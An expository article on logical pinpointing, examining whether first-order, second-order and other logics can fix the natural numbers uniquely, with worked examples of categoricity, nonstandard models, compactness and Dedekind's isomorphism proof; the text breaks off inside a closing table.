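# Logical Pinpointing: Whether a Formal Specification Can Fix a Concept Uniquely

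## What it means to fix a concept by axioms

Logical pinpointing is the attempt to fix what a word means by writing axioms, statements in a formal language that hold only of the thing the writer has in mind. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), an essay about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), but the practice is older. In 1888 the German mathematician Richard Dedekind stated a few conditions on a series of objects and proved that any two series meeting them have the same structure, which he took to justify speaking of *the* numbers.

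Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and reasoning, starts from a puzzle about truth. People can talk about a physical thing because chains of cause and effect lead to it. Numbers take up no space and cause nothing, so no such chain leads to them, yet "2 + 2 = 4" is true and "2 + 2 = 3" is not. Yudkowsky finds it unsatisfying to say only that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from premises people assume, because two apples and two apples seem to have made four before anyone was around to assume anything.

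He imagines explaining numbers to a mathematical logician who came into existence five minutes earlier and has never heard of them. Reciting "0, 1, 2, 3" doesn't tell the logician what numbers are, so the speaker has to state rules. The logician keeps describing things that obey all the rules so far but are plainly not the numbers, such as two objects that each come next after the other. The speaker then adds a rule to exclude them. Eventually the logician concludes that the rules pick out a single structure, and that every meaningful statement about numbers is already true or false in it. On this account, an axiom is part of the answer to "what are you talking about?", and the study of numbers is the study of what follows from that answer.

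The announcement contains more than one claim, and the claims can come apart. Seeing how takes a little vocabulary.

### Models and consequences

The sentence "he is killing all of them" is neither true nor false until somebody says who "he" is and what "they" are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*, which gives this example, "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "they" are the pigeons in his loft. This information is an interpretation, and an interpretation that makes the sentence true is a *model* of it. If Alfonso spares a pigeon, the sentence is false under this interpretation, so the interpretation is not a model. An *axiom* is a sentence, such as "nobody is taller than himself", laid down as a condition on interpretations. A model of a list of axioms is a collection of objects, with relations among them, in which all the axioms are true. A model that differs from what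 the writer had in mind is an unintended model.

Most definitions have many models, and this is not a problem. A lawyer's definition of a trust, in which one person hands property to a second who holds it for the benefit of a third, fits every trust, and would be a poor definition if it fitted only one. Pinpointing a concept, however, requires axioms that have only one model, up to isomorphism.

Two models are *isomorphic*, or have the same structure, when their objects pair up one to one so that each relation holds among objects in one model exactly when it holds among their partners in the other. For example, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, ordered by time, are isomorphic to A, B and C, ordered alphabetically.

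A sentence is a *logical consequence* of some axioms when it is true in every model of them. This definition goes back to Alfred Tarski's work of 1936, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* explains. For example, "no monarch is infallible" follows from "all monarchs are human" and "no human is infallible", and it would follow whatever "monarch" meant.

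In *first-order logic* the words "all" and "some" range over objects only, as in "everything is red or blue". In *second-order logic* they also range over properties and relations of objects, as in "whatever property Ann has, Bob has too". Yudkowsky's claim of a single structure depends on this difference, because the rule that completes his list is second-order. It concerns every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. Early logicians, including Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert, used the two logics side by side as if the difference were slight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019).

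### Three objects in a line, three in a ring

Anyone can check small cases completely by hand. Take a single relation, "comes before", and four axioms:

- There are exactly three objects.
- Nothing comes before itself.
- If x comes before y, and y comes before z, then x comes before z.
- Of any two different objects, one comes before the other.

These axioms are all first-order. "Exactly three" can be written as "there are x, y and z, no two of them the same, and every object is x, y or z". Gold, silver and bronze medals are a model of the axioms if "comes before" means "outranks", and breakfast, lunch and dinner are a model if it means "is earlier than".

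At least one object has nothing before it. If every object had another before it, stepping backwards through the three would eventually lead back to an object already passed, and that object would come before itself, which the axioms forbid. There cannot be two such objects, because one of them would come before the other. The same reasoning yields exactly one last object, and the remaining one is in the middle. Any two models therefore match in exactly one way, first with first, middle with middle, and last with last. Each place can also be described using only "comes before"; the first object, for example, is the one that nothing comes before.

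Now take the relation "beats", with these axioms:

- There are exactly three objects.
- Every object beats exactly one object.
- For every object, exactly one object beats it.
- Nothing beats itself.

Rock, paper and scissors are a model. In any model, let a be any object, b the object that a beats, and c the remaining object. If b beat a, c would have nothing left to beat but itself. So b beats c, and c beats a. Every model is therefore a directed ring of three, and all models are isomorphic.

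But the proof could begin with *any* object, so there are three ways to match two rings, and three ways to match a ring with itself. Sending rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock leaves "beats" holding exactly where it held before. A rearrangement of a model's objects that preserves all its relations is an *automorphism*. Because of this one, any description in terms of "beats" that is true of rock is also true of scissors, so no such description can be true of rock alone. Yudkowsky's listener, on hearing these axioms, would know the whole structure of the game but not which object was rock.

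The ring axioms are stricter than the line axioms, so looseness is not the problem. Of the 512 possible two-place relations on three given objects (each of the nine ordered pairs is either in or out), the line axioms permit six and the ring axioms permit two. Adding further truths about "beats" would not help, because they all follow from the axioms already. Adding "Rock" to the vocabulary as the name of one object does help, because the other two can then be identified as the object that Rock beats and the object that beats Rock. The axioms still leave open which object "Rock" names.

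Many familiar mathematical structures have the ring's symmetry. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, lists the integers under addition, where 5 and −5 play the same role, the complex numbers, where i and −i play the same role, and the Euclidean plane, where any point can stand in for any other. Räz (2015), in *Say My Name*, considers the extreme case of four objects with no relations, where each of the 24 rearrangements is an automorphism. He observes that mathematicians tell such objects apart by using labels from outside the structure, such as the numerals 1 to 4. Both papers belong to a dispute over whether a mathematical object is anything more than a place in a structure.

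Väänänen (2020) points out in *Tracing Internal Categoricity* that any two models of the second-order axioms for the natural numbers can be matched in only one way that preserves their structure, whereas the same infinite collection without its ordering can be matched with itself in as many ways as there are real numbers.

### Four standards of success

The same theorem about axioms can support one philosophical conclusion but not another. This is the main lesson that Maddy and Väänänen (2022) draw from comparing Dedekind with later writers in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*. So it matters what someone means by saying that axioms "fix" a concept, and the claim has at least four meanings.

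Fixing a concept by axioms may mean that, for each sentence in the axioms' vocabulary, either the sentence or its negation is a consequence of the axioms. Logicians call such axioms *complete*. Yudkowsky's logician claims at least this much by saying that every statement about numbers is already true or false. Whether anyone can prove that a given statement is true or false is a separate question. In first-order logic, every consequence of the axioms has a proof from them, but no proof system for second-order logic can guarantee this.

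A stronger claim is that all models of the axioms are isomorphic, in which case the axioms are called *categorical*. The geometer Oswald Veblen introduced the word at the suggestion of the philosopher John Dewey, as Väänänen recounts. Veblen saw that categorical axioms are also complete, because isomorphic models agree on every sentence. Complete axioms need not be categorical, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* gives a standard example, the set of all first-order sentences about addition and multiplication that are true of the real numbers. This set is complete, since every question in that vocabulary can be answered from it. But by a result of Tarski's, its models are the real-closed fields, and some of these have too few members to match the reals one to one.

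Dedekind defined the natural numbers by taking an endless series that consists only of a first member and the chain of its successors, ignoring what the members were, and keeping only their order. For all this showed, a different starting series might have given different numbers, so he proved that all such series are isomorphic. Maddy and Väänänen judge that he succeeded in his aim of describing the numbers without appealing to intuitions of space or time.

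The line and the ring meet this standard because they are finite. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Categoric system of axioms* states that every finite structure has categorical first-order axioms, and that categorical first-order axioms have only finite models. The numbers are infinite, so no first-order axioms for them are categorical.

Other disputes are about whether the axioms settle what a single word applies to, given what all the other terms apply to. The usual axioms for addition settle "minus" once 0 and plus are fixed, because −a is the number that gives 0 when added to a. But 0 and minus do not settle plus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also remarks. For example, on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, ordinary clock addition makes 1 + 1 equal 2. If 2 and 3 trade places throughout the addition table, 1 + 1 becomes 3. The new addition obeys all the same axioms,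 adding 0 still changes nothing, and every hour keeps its old minus, since 1 and 4 still cancel, as do 2 and 3.

Whether axioms settle a single word is independent of whether they are categorical. The addition axioms settle "minus" but are not categorical, since they have models of many sizes, including the five-hour clock and the infinite series of whole numbers. The ring axioms with the extra name "Rock" are categorical, but someone who knows exactly which object beats which still cannot tell from them which object is Rock.

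The most demanding standard is that the axioms tie a word to the very thing the writer meant. Here isomorphism is no longer enough.

### Unique and wrong

Moritz Pasch, a German geometer, insisted in 1882 that the axioms of geometry give no meaning to "point" or "line" and only relate the concepts to one another. Russell (1919), in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, made a similar complaint about Giuseppe Peano's five axioms for the natural numbers, which closely resemble the rules in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Russell pointed out that the axioms still hold if "0" means 100 and "number" covers everything from 100 onwards. They also hold of the even numbers, with "successor" meaning "plus two", and of the series 1, ½, ¼ and so on, with "successor" meaning "half". Each of these readings is isomorphic to the intended one, so a proof of categoricity cannot exclude them. Peano assumes that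 nobody will read "0" as 100, or as Cleopatra's Needle. People also want numbers that give "the right allowance of fingers and eyes and noses", as Russell put it, when they count, and true formulas alone don't guarantee that.

In pure arithmetic, it makes no difference if a reader takes "0" to mean 100 and adjusts the other words to suit. That reader will accept exactly the theorems that everyone else accepts, and Yudkowsky claims uniqueness only up to isomorphism. He also argues that theorems about numbers hold of apples in a bowl because, as long as no apple appears or vanishes, the apples behave as the axioms require. Clouds do not, because they merge when they meet. This account of counting seems right but incomplete. To apply arithmetic to the apples, somebody has to recognise that the empty bowl corresponds to "0" and that putting in one more apple corresponds to "successor", and Peano's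 axioms don't specify either correspondence.

Axioms can therefore fix a unique structure without capturing the intended concept. The axioms for the line hold of the three medals just as well if "comes before" means "is worth less than". The structure is the same, but bronze comes first. A writer can also specify the wrong structure. The real numbers have categorical second-order axioms too, so a person who wanted the counting numbers but wrote those axioms down by mistake could still prove that they have a unique model. The proof cannot catch the error because it only compares the models of the axioms with one another. Catching it requires comparing them with what people already understand by the word, an understanding that Russell thought was real but not yet articulate.

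Yudkowsky ends his dialogue by asking where we would find justice or mercy if we find numbers through axioms. Specifying which things the numbers are takes a lot of care. Is that a reason to expect as much difficulty, or more, in specifying moral concepts and the goals of an AI system?

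## First-order axioms for the natural numbers and the models they let in

The dialogue in *Logical Pinpointing* alternates between presenting an unintended model and adding an axiom that excludes it. This method would work on any specification. For the natural numbers, the vocabulary starts with the name 0 and the operation "successor", written S, so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Suppose that every number has exactly one successor. The unintended models then appear in the order below, where each arrow leads from an object to its successor.

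| Unintended model | What it looks like | Axiom that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers that succeed each other | 0 → 1 → 0 | 0 is not the successor of any number |
| A chain that loops back | 0 → 1 → 2 → 1 | Numbers with the same successor are the same number |
| A second starting point | 0 → 1 → 2 → …, and beside it A → B → C → … | 0 is the only number that is not a successor |
| A separate loop | 0 → 1 → 2 → …, and beside it A → B → C → A | First-order induction |
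| A separate chain, endless in both directions | 0 → 1 → 2 → …, and beside it … → A → B → C → … | No first-order axiom; second-order induction removes it |

Under the axioms in the top two rows, the chain from 0 never returns to an object it has passed. If it returned to 5, say, then 5 would be the successor of both 4 and the last object before the return. Objects with the same successor are the same object, so the chain would already have returned to 4 one step earlier. The same reasoning leads back to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which is impossible because 0 is not a successor. Every remaining model therefore has infinitely many objects.

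Dedekind went through much the same list in a letter of 27 February 1890 to H. Keferstein, a Hamburg schoolteacher who had criticised his work on numbers. Tapp (2016), in *Richard Dedekind*, prints the letter in the original German. Keferstein thought that a few facts captured the number series completely: every number has a successor, different numbers have different successors, and 1 (where Dedekind's series starts) is the only number that is not a successor. Dedekind replied that these facts would still hold if somebody added other objects, as long as each extra object was the successor of exactly one other extra object. He could choose the extras so that hardly any theorem of arithmetic survived. The English translation that Maddy and Väänänen quote calls these extras "alien intruders". Dedekind wrote that getting rid of them was one of the hardest points of his analysis.

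Dedekind refused to exclude nonstandard elements by defining a number as anything you reach from 1 by counting on finitely many times. He considered this blatantly circular, because "finitely many times" presupposes the numbers. Saying that you get there "eventually" is no better, and he compared it to "Karam sipo tatura", three words he had made up. His own solution ranges over collections of objects, which takes it into second-order logic. First-order logic cannot express the counting definition either, because the formula "x is 0, or x is S0, or x is SS0, or …" would be infinitely long, and formulas must be finite.

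### Induction, one formula at a time

The second-order rule that completes Yudkowsky's list is *induction*: anything true of 0, and true of the successor of every number it is true of, is true of all numbers. First-order logic has a substitute. For each formula φ(x) that the vocabulary allows, such as "x is not its own successor", there is a separate axiom:

- If φ(0), and if φ(Sx) whenever φ(x), then φ(x) for every x.

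Logicians call this family of axioms a *schema*. It is infinite, but a computer can check whether a given sentence belongs to it.

The induction schema rules out every separate loop. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, shows this for a loop of three. Let φ(x) be "x is not SSSx". This is true of 0, because 0 is not a successor. If φ were false of Sx, then Sx would equal SSSSx, and since no two numbers share a successor, x would equal SSSx, making φ false of x as well. So whenever φ is true of x, it is also true of Sx. By induction, φ is true of every number, so no number is three steps from itself. A similar formula for each other length rules out loops of that length.

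Induction also makes the earlier axiom "0 is the only number that is not a successor" redundant. Let φ(x) be "x is 0 or x is a successor". This is true of 0 and of every successor, so by induction it is true of every number. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Reid, 2013) accordingly omits the axiom from its list.

A separate chain that is endless in both directions is harder to exclude. An instance of the induction schema would exclude it only if the formula were true of 0, true of the successor of every number it was true of, and false somewhere on the extra chain. No formula written with only 0 and S meets all three conditions, so the ordinary numbers with one such chain added satisfy the entire schema.

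### Addition, multiplication and the blocks

Second-order logic can define addition as a relation that behaves in a certain way. In first-order logic, addition and multiplication need symbols and axioms of their own:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

These equations give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, or 1 + 1 = 2. *First-order Peano arithmetic*, or PA, consists of the axioms in the top two rows of the table, these four equations, and the induction schema for every formula in the larger vocabulary. PA is weaker than the system Peano published in 1889, which stated induction for all classes of numbers.

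More vocabulary means more formulas, and so more instances of induction that might exclude the extra chain. A model can no longer have just one extra chain. Suppose a model contains a *nonstandard number* w, an object that is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA proves that the only numbers below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, and likewise for every other ordinary number. It also proves that of any two different numbers one is larger. So w is larger than every ordinary number. The numbers w + 1, w + 2 and so on come after it. Since w is not 0, it also has a predecessor, w − 1, which cannot be ordinary either and so has its own predecessor, without end. The number w therefore belongs to a block ordered like the integers, …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ….

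Because w is larger than every ordinary number, w + w is larger than w + 1, w + 2 and everything else in w's block, so it belongs to a higher block. PA proves that every number is even or odd, so either w or w − 1 has a half, and by the same reasoning this half belongs to a lower block. There is also a block between any two others. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* proves this by taking an even number from each block. Their average is also a number, and it is too far from both to share a block with either.

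These blocks never produce the contradiction that Yudkowsky's questioner hopes for. A model is *countable* if its objects can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved that any two countable orders are isomorphic if they have no first or last member and always have another member between any two. The blocks of a countable nonstandard model form such an order, and so do the rational numbers (the fractions). The model therefore consists of the ordinary 0, 1, 2, … followed by one copy of the integers for each rational number, with the copies arranged in the order of the rationals. *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) describes the order this way. *On Non-Standard Models of Büchi Arithmetics* (2023) derives the same order for a system that has addition but no general multiplication, so the order does not depend on multiplication.

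All countable nonstandard models share this order, but they differ in their arithmetic. *On Non-Standard Models of Büchi Arithmetics* illustrates how this can happen. The positive solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2, have the same order as the positive rational numbers. But every positive rational comes from multiplying and dividing 1 by whole numbers, and no single starting number gives all the solutions in this way. *Topological models of arithmetic* (2018) states that PA has as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers, and proves that each can have the rational numbers as its objects, with continuous functions as its addition and multiplication. By Tennenbaum's theorem, no computer could carry out addition in any countable nonstandard model.

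### Every truth as an axiom

The blocks follow if a nonstandard number exists, but such a number might contradict some instance of induction, or some truth about numbers that nobody has thought of adding as an axiom. A short argument rules this out for all first-order axioms at once.

The argument relies on the *compactness theorem*: if every finite part of a collection of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole collection has a model. Suppose a collection has no model. Then a contradiction is a consequence of it, because there is no model in which the collection is true and the contradiction false. By the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929, every consequence of first-order axioms has a proof, so the contradiction has a proof. That proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many sentences from the collection, and those sentences have no model either. Reid credits compactness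 to Gödel in 1930, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the Russian mathematician Anatolii Mal'tsev with the 1938 version for vocabularies of any size.

*True arithmetic* is the collection of all first-order sentences about 0, S, + and × that are true of the natural numbers. Nobody could write this collection down, but it contains every axiom anyone could correctly propose in this vocabulary. We can extend it with a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on, one for each ordinary number.

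Any finite part of the enlarged collection contains only finitely many of the new sentences. If the last of them is "c is greater than 1,000", the ordinary numbers are a model of that part, with c as the name of 1,001. So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the whole collection has one. Every truth of arithmetic holds in this model, but c names something greater than every ordinary number. The model cannot be isomorphic to the ordinary numbers, because infinitely many objects come before c and only finitely many come before any ordinary number. Removing the name c from the vocabulary does not change this, because the object it named remains in the model.

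Therefore, no list of first-order axioms, finite or infinite, can single out the natural numbers. If the axioms are all true of the natural numbers, they are part of true arithmetic, so the model just described also satisfies them.

Enlarging the vocabulary doesn't repair the list. Suppose a writer adds the predicate "ordinary", meaning it to apply to 0, 1, 2 and so on, along with every truth about it, including "every number is ordinary". The same argument applies to the enlarged collection, and in the resulting model c counts as ordinary too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* explains that embedding arithmetic in a richer theory, such as the theory of real numbers or of sets, fails for the same reason. Everyday counting doesn't help much either because, as MIT OpenCourseWare observes, people count things only with numbers near the beginning of the series, and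 every model has the same beginning.

A model with nonstandard numbers can still satisfy every instance of the induction schema. In such a model, the ordinary numbers include 0 and the successor of each ordinary number, but they are not all the numbers there are. If some formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers, its instance of the schema would be false. Every instance is true, so there is no such formula. So if every ordinary number passes a first-order test, some nonstandard number passes it too, however intricate the test is.

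The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem discovered non-standard models of arithmetic before compactness was a familiar tool. His paper *Über die Nicht-charakterisierbarkeit der Zahlenreihe mittels endlich oder abzählbar unendlich vieler Aussagen* (1934) proves what its title states, that no finite or countable list of statements about numbers alone can characterise the number series. His model consists of functions on the ordinary numbers. The constant functions represent the ordinary numbers, and a function that grows without limit counts as larger than all of them. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, points out that Skolem's theorem presupposes the ordinary numbers, since it describes a system that is *not* isomorphic to them. Skolem saw the result as a limitation of the axioms and did not doubt the numbers themselves, although he did use an earlier result about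 models to support his doubts about uncountable sets.

### Models of other sizes

The earlier result is one of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, which concern the number of objects in a model. For a vocabulary with finitely or countably many symbols, they are:

- *Downward.* If a model is uncountable, then for every smaller infinite size, some of its objects form a model of that size that agrees with the original on every first-order sentence.
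- *Upward.* If a model is infinite, then for every larger size, it can grow into a model of that size that agrees with the original on every first-order sentence.

The upward theorem follows from compactness. We can add as many new names to the language as the desired size requires, and an axiom for each pair that the two names stand for different objects. Any finite set of the old and new axioms mentions only finitely many of the new names, and any infinite model of the old axioms has enough objects for them. By compactness, all the axioms together have a model. It is at least as large as desired, and the downward theorem reduces it if it is too large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski first proved the upward theorem, and Skolem did not believe it because he did not believe in uncountable sizes.

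A first-order specification of the natural numbers thus also has models with as many objects as there are real numbers, and a first-order specification of the real numbers has countable models. Gaifman remarks that Skolem's nonstandard numbers do not follow from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. He means the downward theorem, which could not produce them because the natural numbers are already countable. First-order axioms cannot require a model to be countable, and even if they could, the countable nonstandard models would remain.

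### Missing truths are a separate problem

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which people sometimes blame for these unintended models, is a separate result. It says that if a computer could list a set of axioms, and the set is consistent and includes PA, then the axioms neither prove nor disprove some sentence of arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser later proved this general form. For example, PA cannot prove its own consistency. Jananthan, in *Weird Models*, also lists Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers grow enormously but always return to 0.

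Truths that the axioms leave unproved let in unintended models. PA does not prove its own consistency, so PA together with the sentence "PA is inconsistent" has a model. The Open Logic Project's *Models of Arithmetic* explains why this model must contain a nonstandard element. Gödel's method gives each proof a code number, so "PA is inconsistent" means that some number is the code of a proof of a contradiction. PA proves of each ordinary number that it is not such a code, so the element that makes the sentence true cannot be an ordinary number.

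*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* describes the same effect in a computer program. If a program never halts but PA cannot prove this, then PA has a model in which the program halts at a nonstandard step, after all the ordinary ones. But if a program really halts at step 97, it does so in every model of PA, because every model contains 97.

Reid uses incompleteness to show how many models PA has. PA leaves some sentence undecided, so we can add either that sentence or its negation as an axiom. Each of the two enlarged lists leaves another sentence undecided, and so on. There are as many infinite sequences of these choices as there are real numbers. By compactness, the axioms from each sequence have a model. If two sequences differ, the sentence where they first differ is true in the models of one and false in the models of the other.

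Adding every true sentence of arithmetic to PA gives true arithmetic, which excludes every model of PA that disagrees with the ordinary numbers on some sentence. True arithmetic leaves no sentence undecided, so the incompleteness theorem does not apply to it. But it still has a nonstandard model, by compactness, and that model agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence in the vocabulary of arithmetic.

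There are still just as many countable models as before. Given any collection of prime numbers, we can add to true arithmetic a name c and sentences saying that c is divisible by each prime in the collection and by no other ordinary prime. Any finite set of these sentences holds when c is the product of the chosen primes it mentions. By compactness and the downward theorem, some countable model contains a number whose ordinary prime divisors are exactly the primes in the collection. But a countable model has only countably many numbers, so its numbers can represent only countably many collections in this way. There are as many collections as there are real numbers, so covering them all takes that many models.

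True arithmetic would be enough for someone who only wants the right answer to every arithmetical question, if anyone could write it down. Its nonstandard models cause trouble when the numbers are used to describe something else. Suppose a specification requires only that a machine stop at step d, for some number d, and allows d to be arbitrarily large. By compactness, the specification has a model in which d is nonstandard. In that model the machine is still running at every ordinary step, so the writer would say that it doesn't stop, even though the model satisfies the specification.

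### What first-order axioms can fix

A single first-order sentence is enough to pin down a finite structure with finitely many relations, and writing it is mechanical. For rock, paper and scissors, the sentence is "there are x, y and z, all different, and everything is one of them; x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, and nothing beats anything else". With 100 objects and one two-place relation, the writer would have to state for each of the 10,000 pairs whether the relation holds, which is tedious but leaves nothing unspecified. A writer who needs the natural numbers only up to 256 can therefore specify them exactly.

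The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems imply that first-order axioms cannot fix an infinite structure uniquely, but the axioms may still fix it among models of a chosen size. The University of Colorado's *ω-categorical structures* defines axioms as categorical *at a size* if they have exactly one model of that size, up to isomorphism. nLab's *omega-categorical structure* gives as an example the kind of order that the blocks have. The axioms for this order are the ones for a line, without the limit of three objects, plus "there is another object between any two" and "there is no first or last object". These are all first-order, and they have only one countable model.

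The proof builds the matching one pair at a time. We list the objects of two countable models and match the first object on one list with any object on the other. Then we take the first unmatched object on the second list. It comes before, after or between the objects already matched, and the other model has an unmatched object in the corresponding place, because it has no ends and always has something between any two objects. We match these two and keep alternating between the lists. Because we always take the first unmatched object, every object in both models is eventually matched.

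The same axioms do not fix a unique model at larger sizes. The real numbers satisfy them, and so do the real numbers followed by a copy of the rationals, which together have the same number of objects as the real numbers alone. The two models are not isomorphic, because only the second has intervals with countably many objects.

The reverse is true of the axioms about 0 and S from the table, together with the exclusion of loops. They have many countable models but, up to isomorphism, only one model of each uncountable size. Every model consists of the ordinary chain and any number of extra chains. A countable model may have no extra chains, one, two or infinitely many. But each chain has only countably many objects, so an uncountable model must have as many chains as objects. Two uncountable models of the same size therefore have equally many chains and are isomorphic.

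This also shows why induction for formulas in 0 and S cannot rule out extra chains. Suppose some sentence in this vocabulary were true in one model of the axioms and false in another. By the upward theorem, the two models would have extensions of the same uncountable size, with the sentence still true in one and false in the other. This is impossible, because models of the axioms of that size are isomorphic and so satisfy the same sentences. Every sentence in this vocabulary that is true of the ordinary numbers, including every instance of induction, is therefore also true in models with extra chains.

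Every model of PA begins with an exact copy of the ordinary numbers, and each ordinary number has a description that fits nothing else, such as "SS0" for 2. But the first-order axioms cannot express that there are no other numbers. *Nonstandard free groups* notes that the ordinary numbers are the only model of PA in which finitely many starting objects generate all the rest by addition. This leads back to Dedekind's circle, because "generate" here means "reach by finitely many additions", and "finitely many" already presupposes the ordinary numbers.

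Some computer scientists avoid the difficulty by stating part of the specification outside the axioms. In *algebraic specification*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they write simple axioms, such as equations, and take the *initial* model as the intended one. A model is initial if there is exactly one structure-preserving map from it into each model of the axioms. The initial model is unique up to isomorphism. For the four equations for addition and multiplication, it is the natural numbers, consisting of 0, S0, SS0 and so on, all different, and nothing else. The equations alone have countless other models. Choosing the initial one involves comparing it with all the others, so the choice is not a further first-order axiom.

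## Stronger logics that single out the natural numbers

A nonstandard number has infinitely many others before it, and no first-order axioms that are true of the natural numbers can forbid this. A writer who needs the natural numbers and nothing else has to use a stronger logic. In second-order logic, three axioms are enough:

- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Numbers with the same successor are the same number.
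- If 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then every number has it.

The last axiom is induction, stated once for all properties instead of once for each formula. Suppose a model contains an extra chain besides the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No first-order formula expresses the property of being an ordinary number, so the induction schema doesn't cover it. The second-order axiom does, because it covers every property, whether or not anyone can express it. Since 0 is ordinary and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary, the axiom requires every number in the model to be ordinary. Nothing on the extra chain is ordinary, so the model violates the axiom.

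### Dedekind's proof

Dedekind's 1888 proof that any two models are isomorphic, available in English in *Essays on the Theory of Numbers*, never relies on the phrase "finitely many". Dedekind calls a collection a *chain* if it contains the successor of each of its members, and he requires the number series to consist of exactly the members shared by all chains containing its first member. The ordinary numbers are one such chain, so nothing else can belong to the series. This requirement serves as the induction axiom.

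Take two models, one with zero 0 and successor S, the other with zero 0* and successor S*. We want to give each object x in the first model a partner f(x) in the second, so that f(0) = 0* and f(Sx) = S*f(x). It is tempting to match 0 with 0*, then 1 with 1*, "and so on", but this would bring back the circularity that Dedekind wanted to avoid. He therefore proves that the matching exists. With the series starting at 0 instead of Dedekind's 1, the proof goes like this:

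1. For each number n in the first model, consider the partial matchings that cover only the numbers from 0 to n and obey the two conditions. For n = 0 there is exactly one, which sends 0 to 0*. If there is exactly one for n, there is exactly one for Sn, because it has to agree with the earlier one up to n and send Sn to the S*-successor of n's partner. By induction in the first model, there is exactly one for every n.
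2. If we cut a longer partial matching down to a shorter range, it still obeys the conditions, so it is the same as the shorter one. The partial matchings therefore never disagree, and together they give every object in the first model a partner.
3. The matching leaves nothing out of the second model. 0* is a partner, and if y is the partner of x, then S*y is the partner of Sx. By induction in the second model, every object there is a partner.
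4. No two objects share a partner. Every number except 0 is a successor, so its partner is a successor too, whereas 0's partner is 0*, which is not. So 0 shares its partner with nothing. Now suppose that x shares its partner with nothing, and that z has the same partner as Sx. Then z is not 0, so z = Sw for some w, and S*f(w) = S*f(x). It follows that f(w) = f(x), so w is x and z is Sx. By induction in the first model, no object shares its partner.

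Step 3 would fail if the second model satisfied only the first-order schema. If that model had an extra chain and the first did not, the matching would pair the elements of the first model with the ordinary numbers of the second and leave the chain unmatched. No instance of the schema would rule this out, because no formula about 0* and S* expresses "is the partner of something in the other model".

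Dedekind concludes that any theorem about the order of one series can be translated into a theorem about every other. The first two steps also prove that exactly one operation satisfies the equations for addition, and then the same for multiplication. Second-order axioms about 0 and S therefore fix the rest of arithmetic too.

Second-order logic can single out much larger structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the real numbers, the complex numbers and the first uncountable well-ordering among its examples. But there are only countably many second-order sentences, so at every infinite size there are many structures that no sentence singles out.

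### Other ways to exclude the extra chains

Someone who needs only the natural numbers can manage with less than "all properties". One option is to add a single new expression to first-order logic, the quantifier "there are only finitely many". The axioms for a line from the first section, without the limit of three objects, then need just two additions:

- For every object, there is another that comes after it.
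- For every object, there are only finitely many that come before it.

Any model of these axioms has the order of the natural numbers, because we can match each object with the number of objects before it. Two objects never get the same number, because the later one has more before it, and no number is missing, because the line never ends. A nonstandard number violates the second addition. But the axioms no longer define "finitely many", so Dedekind would not have accepted them as an analysis of number. He could define it in second-order logic. His definition is that a collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with only some of them, as the natural numbers can be paired with the even numbers, and finite otherwise.

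Another option is to allow infinitely long sentences. The relevant version of *infinitary logic* lets "and" and "or" join any countable list of formulas. The sentence "every number is 0, or S0, or SS0, or …" excludes extra chains, since no object on such a chain is in the list. Together with the first two axioms above, which keep the listed objects distinct, it fixes the natural numbers. Nobody can write this sentence out, but a short rule describes it. Other sentences may have no such rule. For example, all the truths of arithmetic joined by "and" form a sentence of this logic, but no program can list its parts.

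A proof that uses the *omega-rule* can have infinitely many premises. From φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, one for each ordinary number, the rule allows the conclusion that φ is true of every number. PA together with this rule proves every truth of arithmetic. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one in which "not" applies only to equations, so it is enough to prove the true sentences of this form. Calculation proves every true equation between particular numbers and the denial of every false one. A true sentence beginning "some number" follows from one of its true instances. A true sentence beginning "every number" has only true instances, and once each of them is proved, the omega-rule gives the general sentence.

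This does not yet remove the extra chains, because true arithmetic also has nonstandard models. The rule removes them only if we may also apply it to formulas about an arbitrary object. Suppose a model contains an object c that is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then the premises "c is not 0", "c is not 1" and so on are all true. From these premises the rule lets us conclude that c is not any number, which is false because c is one of the numbers in the model. The rule therefore fails in any model with such an object. But a proof that uses the rule has infinitely many premises, so a program checking them one by one would never finish.

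### Lindström's theorem

Each of these methods loses compactness, as would any other that fixes the natural numbers. In a compact logic, the argument from the previous section would again produce a model with a number greater than every ordinary one.

In 1969 the Swedish logician Per Lindström proved a more general result about what stronger logics have to lose. One logic is stronger than another if it can express everything the other can and something more. Lindström's theorem is that no logic stronger than first-order logic keeps both compactness and the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property, which here means that every sentence with an infinite model has a countable one. Logics can differ in which of the two they lose:

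| Logic | Fixes the natural numbers | Compact | Downward property |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | No | Yes | Yes |
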